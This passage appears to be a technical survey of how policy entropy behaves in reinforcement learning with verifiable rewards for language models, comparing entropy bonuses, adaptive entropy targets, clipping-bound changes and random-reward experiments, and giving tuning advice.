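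Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on prompts where all eight responses had failed, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times. During ordinary training, the model began to solve some of these but stopped solving a larger number that it could solve before. Chance explains some of these changes, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will still fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time. The run on failed prompts is better evidence, because the researchers changed which problems the model trained on and measured the effect over whole benchmarks.

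Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 released models trained from starting models that already wrote long chains of reasoning, a case that Yue and colleagues had left open. Yang measured how much of the trained model's accuracy came from problems the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, then subtracted the starting model's accuracy from problems the trained model got wrong in all eight. The net gain was at most 2.1 points on any of four test sets. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang resampled the models or read the solutions.

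*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) found that ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 for some combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it for others, with an average slightly below the base model's. Together, these results suggest that ordinary runs mostly make models more reliable, and that how much they narrow the range of problems a model can solve depends on how long they last and which problems they train on.

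### The case for leaving entropy alone

Some methods lower entropy on purpose and still improve accuracy. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) used the model's own certainty as the only reward, without using correct answers, and reported gains on five benchmarks across model families and sizes. The largest gains are partly an artefact, because the Qwen2.5-Math models started at or near zero after often failing to follow the instructions. Models that already followed instructions also improved, though. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) applies the same idea to semantic entropy, rewarding agreement in meaning between responses. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) lowered entropy during generation, with no training, and reported that this brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to at least the level of GPT-4o on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark.

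Greater certainty alone can raise a model's accuracy, even if the model doesn't learn to solve any new problems. Suppose that on 60% of problems a model gives the right answer half the time and each wrong answer less often. On the other 40% it gives the right answer 10% of the time and some wrong answer more often. Its average accuracy is 34%. If training makes it always give its most frequent answer, accuracy rises to 60%, while pass@8 falls from 83% to 60%.

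The gain disappears when the most frequent answer is usually wrong. *Semantic Voting* (2025) reviews this work and notes that results are inconsistent across models and tasks, and that the method can make models overconfident or even cause collapse.

Falling entropy also occurs in runs that are going well. In *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025), entropy fell under both ordinary GRPO and a modified method that produced better reasoning. A plain entropy bonus kept entropy higher, but entropy spiked after step 1,500, a sign of unstable training.

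Jin and colleagues found that entropy predicts accuracy poorly across benchmarks. But its rank correlation with pass@64 was positive on all five mathematics benchmarks, from 0.13 to 0.59, so in mathematics entropy is a better guide to how many problems a model can solve within 64 attempts than to its accuracy. The correlation was negative on programming and instruction following.

Jin and colleagues did find one harm that accuracy scores don't show: calibration worsened as entropy collapsed. By their definition, a well-calibrated model gives its correct responses higher probabilities than its wrong ones. They trained with entropy-bonus weights of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, where the negative weight rewards certainty. At lower weights, entropy collapsed further and the model became more confident in both right and wrong responses, so its probabilities distinguished them less well. Because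 the researchers set the weight themselves, this is better evidence of cause than their correlations. The harm matters if a program uses the model's probabilities to decide which answers to trust.

### When to raise entropy and when to lower it

*Demystifying Entropy Control in LLM RL Training* (ICML 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sets of findings. It proposes that the effect of changing entropy depends on the "entropy discrepancy", a divergence between the distributions of right and wrong responses. This is roughly how much the model's uncertainty differs between problems it tends to solve and problems it tends to get wrong. According to the paper, encouraging variety helps when the discrepancy is large, and encouraging certainty helps when it is small.

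The program monitors the discrepancy and uses this rule to adjust the weight on the entropy term during training, so that the term rewards variety in some phases and certainty in others. This schedule improved pass@k by 6.7% on AIME 2024 and by 17.52% on puzzles, compared with reinforcement learning without entropy control.

Both headline figures are for pass@k, so they don't show that single answers improved. A gain over no entropy control also doesn't show that switching direction is better than a well-chosen constant bonus. The more relevant comparison is with carefully hand-tuned baselines, which the paper reports the schedule matched or beat.

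A developer can log a rough version of the discrepancy by averaging token entropy separately over right and wrong responses. Averages of 0.15 nats for right responses and 0.45 for wrong ones would be a reason to try more variety first, while 0.15 and 0.17 would be a reason to try more certainty first. These numbers are illustrative, and there is no established threshold for this rough gap.

Averaging entropy separately over right and wrong answers is useful. In *PaperGuide* (2026), which trained small models to search through scientific papers with tools, one model's entropy fell on wrong answers and rose on right ones. A single average could have hidden that the model was becoming more confident in its mistakes. The paper argues that the usual link between entropy and performance does not apply to its task because the tools' output adds uncertainty.

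### A decision procedure for each use

A developer should check whether responses are running into the token limit before attributing a plateau to low entropy. In cases where Yang's starting models often ran out of tokens, 82% of the change in accuracy at limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens came from changes in how often the model finished its answer. More entropy would not fix unfinished answers, and longer responses could make them more common.

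If the model will give one answer per question, the developer should use pass@1 on problems outside the training set to decide whether to intervene. While pass@1 is rising, low entropy is no reason to do so. Once it stops rising, ending the run is usually the least expensive choice. In Chen and colleagues' ordinary run, from epoch 5 to epoch 20, pass@1 rose by 0.4 points on two harder benchmarks and pass@256 fell by 4.6 points. If other software relies on the model's confidence, the developer should also compare the probabilities of right and wrong responses before and after training.

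If the system will draw many samples and a checker will pick out a correct one, the right measure is pass@k at the $k$ planned for deployment. The developer computes it for the starting model and every saved checkpoint, and keeps the best. In the GRPO run in the table above, that would be the last checkpoint for $k = 1$ and the starting model for $k = 256$. Stopping early is often a good compromise. Chen and colleagues compared 5 epochs with 20, using a training method that gives more weight to wrong responses. On OlympiadBench, the shorter run scored higher on pass@256 (77.4% vs. 73.7%) but lower on pass@1 (36.3% vs. 38.5%). For a system that takes a majority vote, the right measure is the accuracy of the vote, because one correct sample among many wrong ones will not win it.

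Low entropy is most likely to be harmful if training will continue, because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong responses. Suppose one model solves each problem 50% of the time, while another solves half the problems 99% of the time and the rest 1% of the time. Both average 50% accuracy. With eight responses per prompt, about 99% of the first model's groups are mixed, compared with about 8% of the second's. The share of mixed groups is therefore a more direct warning sign than entropy.

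If that share is shrinking and pass@1 has stalled, the developer can test whether low entropy is the cause by training two branches from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and number of steps. One branch keeps the old settings and the other raises entropy. If the second branch's final pass@1 is higher by more than benchmark noise, low entropy was probably holding the run back. Otherwise, training on harder problems may be a better use of compute than trying again to raise entropy.

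A run that needs more entropy now may still benefit from less later. Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Scheduling in Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, argue that steady entropy stabilises training while a rapid fall speeds up short-term gains. They therefore hold entropy steady at first and then lower it, on a schedule that depends on the $k$ the developer cares about. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) reports its best results from lowering entropy linearly.

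## Adding an entropy bonus or an entropy target

An entropy bonus is the most direct way to keep a policy random, because it adds entropy to the objective that training maximises. It is a standard tool in robotics and games. With language models, a bonus with a fixed weight has brought small gains at best and has sometimes ruined the model. Researchers therefore now adjust the weight during training, apply the bonus only to certain tokens, or steer entropy towards a target.

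### The bonus and its gradient

With the bonus, the optimiser minimises

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} - \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary loss, $N$ is the number of response tokens in the batch, and $H_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at position $t$. Differentiating the entropy at one position with respect to the logit of token $i$ gives

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = -p_i\,(H + \log p_i)$$

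which is the entropy discriminator $S_i$ with its sign reversed. The bonus raises the logits of tokens with a probability below $e^{-H}$ and lowers the others. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the gradients are −0.31, +0.16 and +0.15.

A real vocabulary is much larger, so suppose those three tokens share 99% of the probability in the same proportions, and 99,997 tokens that make no sense in context share the remaining 1% equally. Each senseless token has a gradient of only 0.0000015, but together their gradients add up to 0.152, or 37% of the total positive gradient. Raising all their logits together would increase entropy faster than raising the logit of either plausible alternative by the same amount. These logits would hardly change if each were a separate parameter, but a network can raise them together, for example by shrinking the internal vector from which it computes all the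 logits. At a position with only one sensible continuation, all the tokens with positive gradients are senseless.

An even split among three plausible tokens has an entropy of 1.10 nats, while a uniform distribution over 100,000 tokens has 11.5. If a program averages the reward term and the bonus over the same tokens, then at a weight of 0.005, 1,000 tokens of uniform noise add a bonus of 58, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. *TRE* (2026) adds that the risk of a bad token accumulates over a response, because one can invalidate all the reasoning after it. With a 0.1% chance of a senseless token at each position, only 5% of 3,000-token responses would contain none.

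Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves an upper bound on the reward lost by adding an entropy bonus. The bound grows with the bonus weight, the response length and the logarithm of the vocabulary size. At realistic settings it is far larger than the maximum reward, so the usual guarantee fails, but this doesn't show that a bonus must do harm. A simulation with 100,000 actions is more informative. In it, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when five or fewer were.

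### Results with a fixed weight

Cui and colleagues tried four weights for the entropy bonus. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect on entropy, and a weight of 0.01 made it explode. A weight of 0.005 held entropy steady, but validation accuracy was no better than with the other baselines.

The range of suitable weights is narrow and depends on the training problems. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a weight of 0.005, and entropy exploded by step 40. On a competition problem, the distribution for the first token had become nearly uniform over the vocabulary, and the text was mostly meaningless. At 0.001, entropy fell almost as it did without a bonus. In one sweep, He and colleagues found no suitable weight. Every value from 0.0005 to 0.01 eventually led to an explosion, while 0.0001 let entropy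 collapse. In another pair of runs, they kept the weight at 0.001 and changed only the set of mathematics problems. Entropy fell steadily on one set and rose steadily on the other.

Several teams nevertheless report a benefit or a successful run with a bonus:

| Run | Bonus | Other settings | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, early test | Fixed, 0.005 compared with 0.001 | Mathematics and code tests | Less collapse and higher test accuracy at 0.005 |
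| He and colleagues, later test | Adaptive, acts below 0.2 nats | 7B model, four updates per batch | No collapse, higher test accuracy |
| Shen | Fixed, 0.002 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 16 responses per prompt | Reached GRPO's best score in 49 GPU-hours instead of 57 |
| Hou and colleagues | Term in the loss | 64 responses per prompt, $\tau$ above 1, penalties for garbled text | Strong final model, bonus not tested alone |

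The disagreement probably comes partly from other settings that affected entropy. Jiang and colleagues had raised the upper clipping bound to 1.28, which itself raises entropy, whereas Cui and colleagues kept it at 1.2 by default. This could explain why 0.005 was too much for Jiang and colleagues but about right for Cui and colleagues. He and colleagues later tested the bonus with four updates per batch, a setting that had caused entropy to collapse quickly, so there was a collapse for the bonus to correct.

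When all the responses to a prompt earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and only the entropy bonus has a gradient (Liao et al.). Such groups of responses become more common as accuracy rises, so a fixed bonus gains influence late in training. Liao et al. blame this effect for the drop in both pass@1 and pass@16 with their bonus. He et al. remove these groups from the batch.

No controlled experiment has tested these differences. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review, notes strong results both with and without an entropy bonus and concludes that the bonus's importance depends heavily on context.

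### Skywork's adaptive weight

He and colleagues, who trained the Skywork models, replaced the fixed weight with a feedback rule. The developer chooses a target entropy $H^*$ and a step size $\Delta$. If $H_k$ is the policy entropy at training step $k$, the weight is

$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } H_k \le H^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad c_{k+1} = \begin{cases} c_k + \Delta & \text{if } H_k < H^* \\ c_k - \Delta & \text{if } H_k > H^* \end{cases}$$

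with $c_0 = 0$. They used a target of 0.2 nats and a step of 0.005. If entropy starts below the target and stays there, the weight is 0, then 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and so on. Once entropy exceeds 0.2, the bonus switches off. The target is therefore a floor, and the rule never pushes entropy down.

The program should keep $c$ from falling below zero, because the loss that He and colleagues define requires a nonnegative weight. Without this limit, $c$ becomes negative while entropy is above the target. After 100 such steps it would be −0.5, and when entropy then dropped below 0.2, the "bonus" would penalize randomness for the next 100 steps.

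They tested the rule on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with four updates per batch. Without a bonus, entropy collapsed and test accuracy stopped improving. With the rule, entropy did not collapse and test accuracy ended higher, but entropy was unstable. They suspect that the bonus was raising the probability of unintended tokens across the whole vocabulary. Entropy was acceptably stable with one or two updates per batch, but they advise against using the rule with many.

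With one update per batch, though, the rule may not be needed. One such run without entropy control scored 69.2% on AIME 2024 and 53.3% on AIME 2025. The released Skywork-OR1-7B, trained with the rule, scored 70.2% and 54.6%. The two runs differed in other ways, so the small gap may not come from the bonus.

An entropy target can also come from other data. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* addresses training sets of only 32 examples, where collapse is more severe. It adds general-knowledge questions to the training data and gives a response extra reward if its sequence of token entropies is closer to the sequences for the general questions than to those for the target task. For Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy on code was 49.5% with mixed data alone and 53.4% with the full method, which adds the extra reward and selects the general questions more carefully.

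### Restricting the bonus to some tokens

Shen's method, AEnt, computes entropy without the least likely tokens. At each position, it drops a fixed share of the vocabulary from the bottom of the probability ranking and rescales the remaining probabilities. It also adjusts the weight of the entropy bonus in proportion to how far entropy lies outside a chosen range, which was 0.15 to 0.24 nats for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With the coefficient of 0.002 used for that model, entropy 0.05 nats below the range changes the weight by 0.0001 per step, one fiftieth of Skywork's step.

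A constant weight gave similar accuracy in Shen's test, but entropy rose sharply midway through training and responses grew longer with repeated reasoning. The restriction therefore seems to account for most of the accuracy gain. It is surprisingly mild, though, because dropping the bottom 33%, as Shen did for this model, still leaves about 100,000 of the vocabulary's 150,000 tokens, including many that make no sense.

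SIREN, the method of Jiang and colleagues, is stricter. At each position it keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. In the example with 99,997 senseless tokens, a total of 0.95 would keep just the three plausible ones. SIREN then applies the bonus only at the positions with the highest entropy in each response. Finally, it replaces the bonus with a penalty on the squared distance between the average entropy $\bar H$ of the selected tokens and its value at the first step, $H_a$:

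$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,(\bar H - H_a)^2$$

Differentiating shows that this acts like an entropy bonus with weight $2\alpha(H_a - \bar H)$. With $\alpha = 0.005$ and entropy 0.2 nats below the target, the weight is 0.002. The weight falls to zero at the target and is negative above it, so unlike Skywork's rule, this also lowers entropy when it is above the target.

This last component mattered most. Without it, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 46.1% to 30.6%, even at a weight of 0.0001, because entropy rose too far. Removing just one of the two restrictions lowered accuracy to 43.1% or 44.0%, depending on which was removed, slightly below the 44.2% reached without a bonus. SIREN's benefit was clearest in majority voting, where accuracy was 54.6%, compared with 48.7% without a bonus.

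### Adding entropy to the advantage

*Reasoning with Exploration* changes the advantage rather than the loss. It adds a term proportional to the token's entropy, treats that entropy as a constant when differentiating, and caps the term so that it cannot reverse the advantage's sign. This is meant to strengthen learning at the minority of positions where the model is uncertain.

The added term can magnify a change in entropy in either direction, and does not itself push entropy up. Suppose the token probabilities at a position are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80 nats. Adding 0.4 times the entropy to an advantage of 1 raises the advantage to 1.32. If the sampled token is the most likely one, entropy then falls by 0.19 per unit step instead of 0.14. If it is the second most likely, entropy rises by 0.44 instead of 0.33. In a wrong response, the term instead weakens the penalty.

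The entropy is also the same whichever token the policy draws at that position, so the term works like a baseline. With fresh samples and the cap inactive, the term adds nothing to the average gradient, so any systematic effect must come from the cap, reused batches or sampling noise. This is consistent with entropy falling in the paper's runs with the modified advantage.

The paper reports that its method gives better reasoning than ordinary GRPO. Jiang and colleagues did not reproduce this gain in their own set-up, where average accuracy was 43.5% with the method and 44.2% without it, and majority-vote accuracy fell from 48.7% to 46.4%. This is weak evidence against the method, because rival methods often do worse in someone else's implementation.

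### Following a prescribed entropy curve

*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* presents Entrocraft, a method that controls entropy by choosing which responses to train on instead of adding a bonus to the loss. The developer sets a range for entropy at each stage of training. If entropy is below the range, the program discards responses with positive advantages, and if it is above, the program discards those with negative advantages. The program keeps all responses when entropy is within the range. An earlier method, EntroPIC, reweights the two groups instead of discarding one.

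The paper explains how the filter controls entropy by proving that rewarding a sufficiently likely response lowers entropy and punishing it raises entropy. With fresh samples, however, the positive and negative parts of an update move the policy in the same direction on average. The measured control still holds, but the filter must achieve it at least partly through clipping, reused batches or the size of the steps.

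Training with a fixed entropy target of 0.5 nats became unstable after about 200,000 samples, because the steps meant to raise entropy relied on wrong responses, which had become scarce. At 90% accuracy, for example, a group of eight responses contains fewer than one wrong response on average. Gradually lowering the target range from 0.6–0.7 to 0.1–0.2 nats avoided the problem, and a linear decline did slightly better than a cosine one. With this schedule, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 13.1% after 100,000 samples to 16.2% after 400,000, while accuracy with ordinary GRPO fell from 9.9% to 9.4%.

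The table compares the main methods with no bonus and with a fixed bonus. Each score is the average accuracy, in per cent, on that paper's mathematics benchmarks.

| Method and model | No bonus | Fixed bonus | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEnt, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| AEnt, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| SIREN, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Entrocraft with GRPO, Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.2 | 47.0 | 53.5 |
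| Entrocraft with GSPO, Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.4 | 47.5 | 49.8 |

A fixed bonus changed accuracy by less than one point in every row. The new methods did better, but the researchers who proposed them ran all the comparisons. Shen also picked each method's checkpoint by its test score, which inflates results. Entrocraft's large gain with GRPO comes partly from AMC 2023, a small benchmark where it scored 7.6 points higher. With GSPO, a related algorithm, it scored 1.6 points lower on that benchmark.

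### A tuning procedure

The published runs support the following order of work, although the exact numbers are starting points that no study has established.

1. *Remove other causes first.* Make one update per batch and drop groups with identical rewards. If entropy then declines slowly and accuracy keeps rising, leave the bonus out.
2. *Set a floor instead of a fixed weight.* Choose the entropy at which the earlier run still had plenty of groups with both right and wrong responses. Copying Skywork's 0.2 is risky, because Shen needed 0.35 to 0.62 nats for a different model. Start the weight at zero, raise it by about 0.0001 per step while entropy is below the floor, and cap it at 0.005. If the software allows only a fixed weight, start at 0.001.
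3. *Restrict the bonus to plausible tokens if the code allows it.* This matters most for long responses.
4. *Watch the first hundred steps closely.* Log entropy, reward, response length and the share of truncated responses, and read some samples. Also log how often the policy draws tokens to which the starting model gives a probability below, say, one in 100,000. If that share climbs along with entropy, the bonus is promoting nonsense. Go back to a checkpoint from before the rise and cut the weight to a fifth.
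5. *Keep watching afterwards.* A quiet start does not clear a weight. In Shen's fixed-weight run, entropy began to swing widely only after step 200.

If entropy falls as before, a fixed weight is worth raising once, to about 0.003. The bonus is worth abandoning if one weight lets entropy collapse and the next higher weight makes it explode, as in He and colleagues' sweep. The same applies if entropy holds steady for a few hundred steps but neither pass@1 nor pass@k beats a branch trained without the bonus. Raising the weight further is then unlikely to help. In Cui and colleagues' runs, a weight of 0.005 kept entropy steady but did not beat the other baselines on validation accuracy, and doubling the weight made entropy explode.

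## Changing the clipping range

Clipping is already part of the loss, so moving its bounds means changing only one or two settings and adds no computation. Raising either bound tends to keep entropy higher.

### Why a ratio bound treats rare tokens differently

The bounds apply to a token's new probability divided by its old one. With an upper bound of 1.2, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.5 can rise to 0.6. The upper bound never limits a token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, because its probability would have to exceed 1 to reach the bound.

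Rare tokens also reach the bounds sooner. The table shows the ratio after an update raises or lowers only the token's own logit by 0.24.

| Starting probability | Ratio after raising the logit | Ratio after lowering the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.27 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 0.97 |

With bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, only the rare token's probability ratio goes above the upper bound or below the lower one. Clip-high therefore mostly keeps rare tokens from becoming more likely, and clip-low mostly keeps them from disappearing.

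The upper bound makes a token's probability grow slowly. Rising from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 22 batches at a bound of 1.2 and about 16 at a bound of 1.28, even if every batch contains the token in a successful response. These figures are approximate because clipping cancels a token's gradient only after its ratio has crossed the bound, so a large step can overshoot. Updates to other text can also move the probability further.

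### DAPO's clip-higher

*DAPO* (2025) introduced clip-higher after entropy collapsed in its first training runs. Tokens clipped at the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2, so *DAPO* raised that bound from 1.2 to 1.28 to let unlikely tokens gain probability faster. It kept the lower bound at 0.8, because lowering it would let training push the probabilities of these tokens towards zero. Entropy stayed higher after the change.

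They trained Qwen2.5-32B with 16 updates per batch, which gives clipping many chances to act. They added their changes one after another and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 each time:

| Change added | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Ignore responses cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| Clip-higher | 38 |
| Penalise overlong responses gradually | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 |
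| Replace prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong | 50 |

Clip-higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points, which is less than one of the benchmark's 30 problems is worth. Its contribution might have been larger or smaller if the developers had added it at another stage, so the ablation is stronger evidence for the whole recipe than for clip-higher.

### Three parts of the entropy change

Park and colleagues' finding that clip-high lowers entropy is consistent with DAPO, where "clip-higher" raised it. Clip-high is the cancelling of an update at the upper bound. Clip-higher raises that bound, so clipping cancels fewer updates and entropy stays higher.

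Park and colleagues split the first-order entropy change at one position into three parts. In the notation used earlier, $S$ is the entropy discriminator and $\bar S$ its average under the policy:

$$\Delta H \approx \eta\, d\,\Big(\underbrace{-\mathrm{Cov}(A, S)}_{\text{reward}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[A^-(\bar S - S)\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{low}}\big]}_{\text{clip-low}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[A^+(\bar S - S)\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{high}}\big]}_{\text{clip-high}}\Big)$$

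Here $d$ is how often the older policy reaches this position. $A^+$ is the advantage when it is positive, $A^-$ is the size of the advantage when it is negative, and each is zero otherwise. The indicators $\mathbf{1}_{\text{low}}$ and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{high}}$ equal 1 for tokens whose ratio is below the lower bound and above the upper bound, respectively.

Each clipping term is the change in entropy that the cancelled updates would have caused, with the sign reversed. For example, when three tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, penalising the rarest lowers entropy by 0.32 nats per unit step. Cancelling that penalty prevents the fall, while cancelling a reward for the same token prevents a rise of the same size. Both effects would change sign if the clipped token were the most likely one.

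The direction therefore depends on whether clipping affects mostly unlikely tokens. Park and colleagues prove that it does when one token at the position has nearly all the probability, which they call the heavy-head assumption. Their proof covers the state after a single update on one sampled token, when that token is the dominant one. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the assumption holds only if the dominant token has a probability of at least about 0.987. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 63% of positions had a token with a probability above 0.99 before training, and 86% did after 360 steps.

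The proof therefore applies only to positions where the model is already almost certain, but most of the entropy is at uncertain positions. The proof's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so clipping may work the same way at uncertain positions, though only an experiment can show whether it does.

Park and colleagues ran such an experiment on Qwen2.5-3B with real rewards and AdamW, the usual optimiser. After one update, they made four copies of the model and optimiser state, then applied the same second update to each with no clipping, clip-low only, clip-high only, or both. Averaged over 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch, clip-low raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 nats and clip-high lowered it by about 0.0015. Because the copies differed only in clipping, this is strong evidence that clipping caused the changes in entropy. Clip-high's effect was more than twice as large as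 clip-low's, even though the clipping widths were equal.

### Training on random rewards

If a coin flip decides each reward, the advantage is unrelated to the token, so the reward part of the formula is zero on average. Any first-order change in entropy then comes from clipping. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with random rewards of this kind, using three random seeds per setting. Raising the lower clipping limit increased entropy, and reducing the upper limit decreased it. With the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2, clipping at the upper limit had the larger effect and entropy fell, but entropy rose when they removed the upper limit.

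Entropy also fell under equal clipping widths in a Llama model and an OLMo model of about the same size. It fell whether the reward was 1 in 30% or 70% of cases, and when the rewards followed a normal distribution. The two bounds still had opposing effects with a KL penalty whose coefficient was 0.001.

Park and colleagues checked the heavy-head assumption by repeating the training with random initial weights, which make every token about equally likely. Entropy varied by only about 0.00005 nats, whichever kind of clipping was active. This supports the assumption only weakly, because entropy is at its maximum when all tokens are equally likely, so no small update changes it to first order.

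These runs may help explain why meaningless rewards can improve a model. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that random rewards raised the scores of Qwen's mathematics models on MATH-500. They attributed the improvement to clip-high, which lets likely responses gain the most probability. Park and colleagues suggest that such training mainly lowers entropy. Lower entropy can help a model whose most frequent answer is usually right, just as rewarding the model's certainty can.

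Lower entropy cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards, because entropy fell in all three model families that Park and colleagues tested, while Shao and colleagues saw clear gains only in Qwen models. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) derive bounds on how much clip-high can change the objective under random rewards, and conclude that clip-high provides no meaningful learning signal. In their experiments, lower entropy alone did not guarantee better performance. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which they take as evidence that the effect isn't limited to models that saw the test problems in earlier training. Other researchers found that random rewards did not consistently improve performance and sometimes made it worse.

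If a new reward in RLVR raises accuracy while entropy falls, training a second copy of the model as a control, with random rewards and the same clipping range, shows how much of the gain depends on the new reward.

### Training on real rewards

With real rewards, the reward part of the formula usually also lowers entropy. In Park and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, entropy fell even with clip-high switched off, a setting that had raised it under random rewards. Adjusting the upper bound can therefore slow the fall but may not stop it.

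The table shows the effect on accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on DAPO's mathematics problems with 8 responses per prompt and 16 updates per batch. The figures are averages over four benchmarks, in per cent, with the standard deviation across three runs.

| Clipping | Accuracy | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both bounds (0.8 and 1.2) | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.7 |
| Clip-low off | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 4.7 |
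| Clip-high off | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 58.5 ± 2.6 |

Switching off clip-high raised pass@32 by five points and left accuracy unchanged. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, from 26.3% to 38.2%. Removing either bound also made training less dependable, increasing the standard deviation of pass@32 across runs on MATH-500 from 1.2 points to more than 11. Raising the bound moderately is safer than removing it.

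Park and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with 15 combinations of bounds. The upper bound ranged from 1.2 to 1.3 and the lower from 0.7 to 0.9. Entropy changed gradually with both bounds over most of this grid, and it correlated strongly with pass@32 but not clearly with accuracy. Raising the lower bound is thus a second way to keep entropy up, but raising it from 0.85 to 0.9 made entropy explode at every upper bound tested.

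### Bounds that change during training

A fixed clipping bound that suits the start of a run may be wrong later, so some methods adjust it from measured entropy. ADAPO, from *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keeps the lower bound at 0.8 and starts the upper bound at 1.28. It increases the upper bound's distance from 1 by 5% whenever entropy is below its initial value and decreases it by 5% whenever entropy is above, keeping the bound between 1.2 and 1.32. Three increases take the bound from 1.28 to 1.32, so if entropy stays below its initial value, the bound soon reaches 1.32 and stays there.

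*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the clipping bound depend on the token's current probability. A high fixed bound helps rare tokens, but it also lets likely ones become more likely, which lowers entropy. The paper's tests confirmed that rewarding a likely token lowers entropy and rewarding an unlikely one raises it, and that penalties do the opposite.

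Their upper width shrinks as the token's current probability $p$ grows. With an illustrative width of $0.3 - 0.2p$, a token that starts at 0.01 can rise to 0.013, and one that starts at 0.8 can rise to 0.897, compared with 0.96 under a fixed bound of 1.2. A token that starts at 0.9, which the fixed bound would not limit, can rise only to 0.992. Varying the lower width in the same way lets training suppress unlikely tokens further, and entropy declined steadily when they did this.

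Adjusting both clipping bounds can raise or lower entropy. One schedule starts with a wider upper range for unlikely tokens, returns it to normal by the middle of the run, and then widens the lower range. Another switches to raising entropy when it falls to a fifth of its initial value, and back to lowering it when it exceeds a ceiling that declines over the run. In the reported experiments, the schedules reduced entropy collapse and beat earlier methods on several benchmarks with two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

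*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) sets the clipping bound according to the number of correct responses in the group. Without division by the standard deviation, a correct response has an advantage of 0.875 if it is the only one among eight, and 0.125 if seven are correct. Tokens in the rare correct response get seven times the weight, so they reach a fixed bound sooner and lose more of their gradient. The adaptive bound is meant to keep updates proportional to the advantage after clipping begins.

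CISPO, which MiniMax introduced in 2025, keeps part of the gradient for tokens whose importance ratio exceeds the bound. It caps the ratio and uses it to weight the token's update. With a cap of 1.28, a rewarded token whose ratio has reached 1.5 gets a weight of 1.28, whereas ordinary clipping would give it no update. The probabilities of rare tokens can then keep growing within a batch, but the limit on how far the policy moves is weaker.

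### When each batch is used once

If training makes only one update per batch, clipping never takes effect, so changing its bounds makes no difference. Entropy can still collapse, because the reward still drives the updates.

*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* proposes OPEFO for this case. The program estimates how much each token's update will change entropy, then adds up the increases, $U$, and the sizes of the decreases, $D$. It multiplies updates that raise entropy by $1+\lambda$ and those that lower it by $1-\lambda$, where

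$$\lambda = \frac{D - U}{D + U}$$

If the increases total 2 and the decreases 3, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and both totals become 2.4. The estimated changes then cancel without an entropy bonus or dependence on an older policy.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for two models, and pass@32 on AIME 2024 for the first model. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Updates per batch | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Pass@32 |
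|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8 | 45.5 | 44.8 | 59.8 |
| Clip-higher | 8 | 49.8 | 49.1 | 57.7 |
| GRPO | 1 | 50.1 | 50.1 | 61.3 |
| OPEFO | 1 | 52.4 | 51.9 | 62.4 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary GRPO came from switching to one update per batch at a higher learning rate. This change did at least as well as clip-higher and took slightly less time per batch. Clip-higher raised accuracy but lowered pass@32 on AIME 2024, whereas Park and colleagues saw a gain from removing clip-high.

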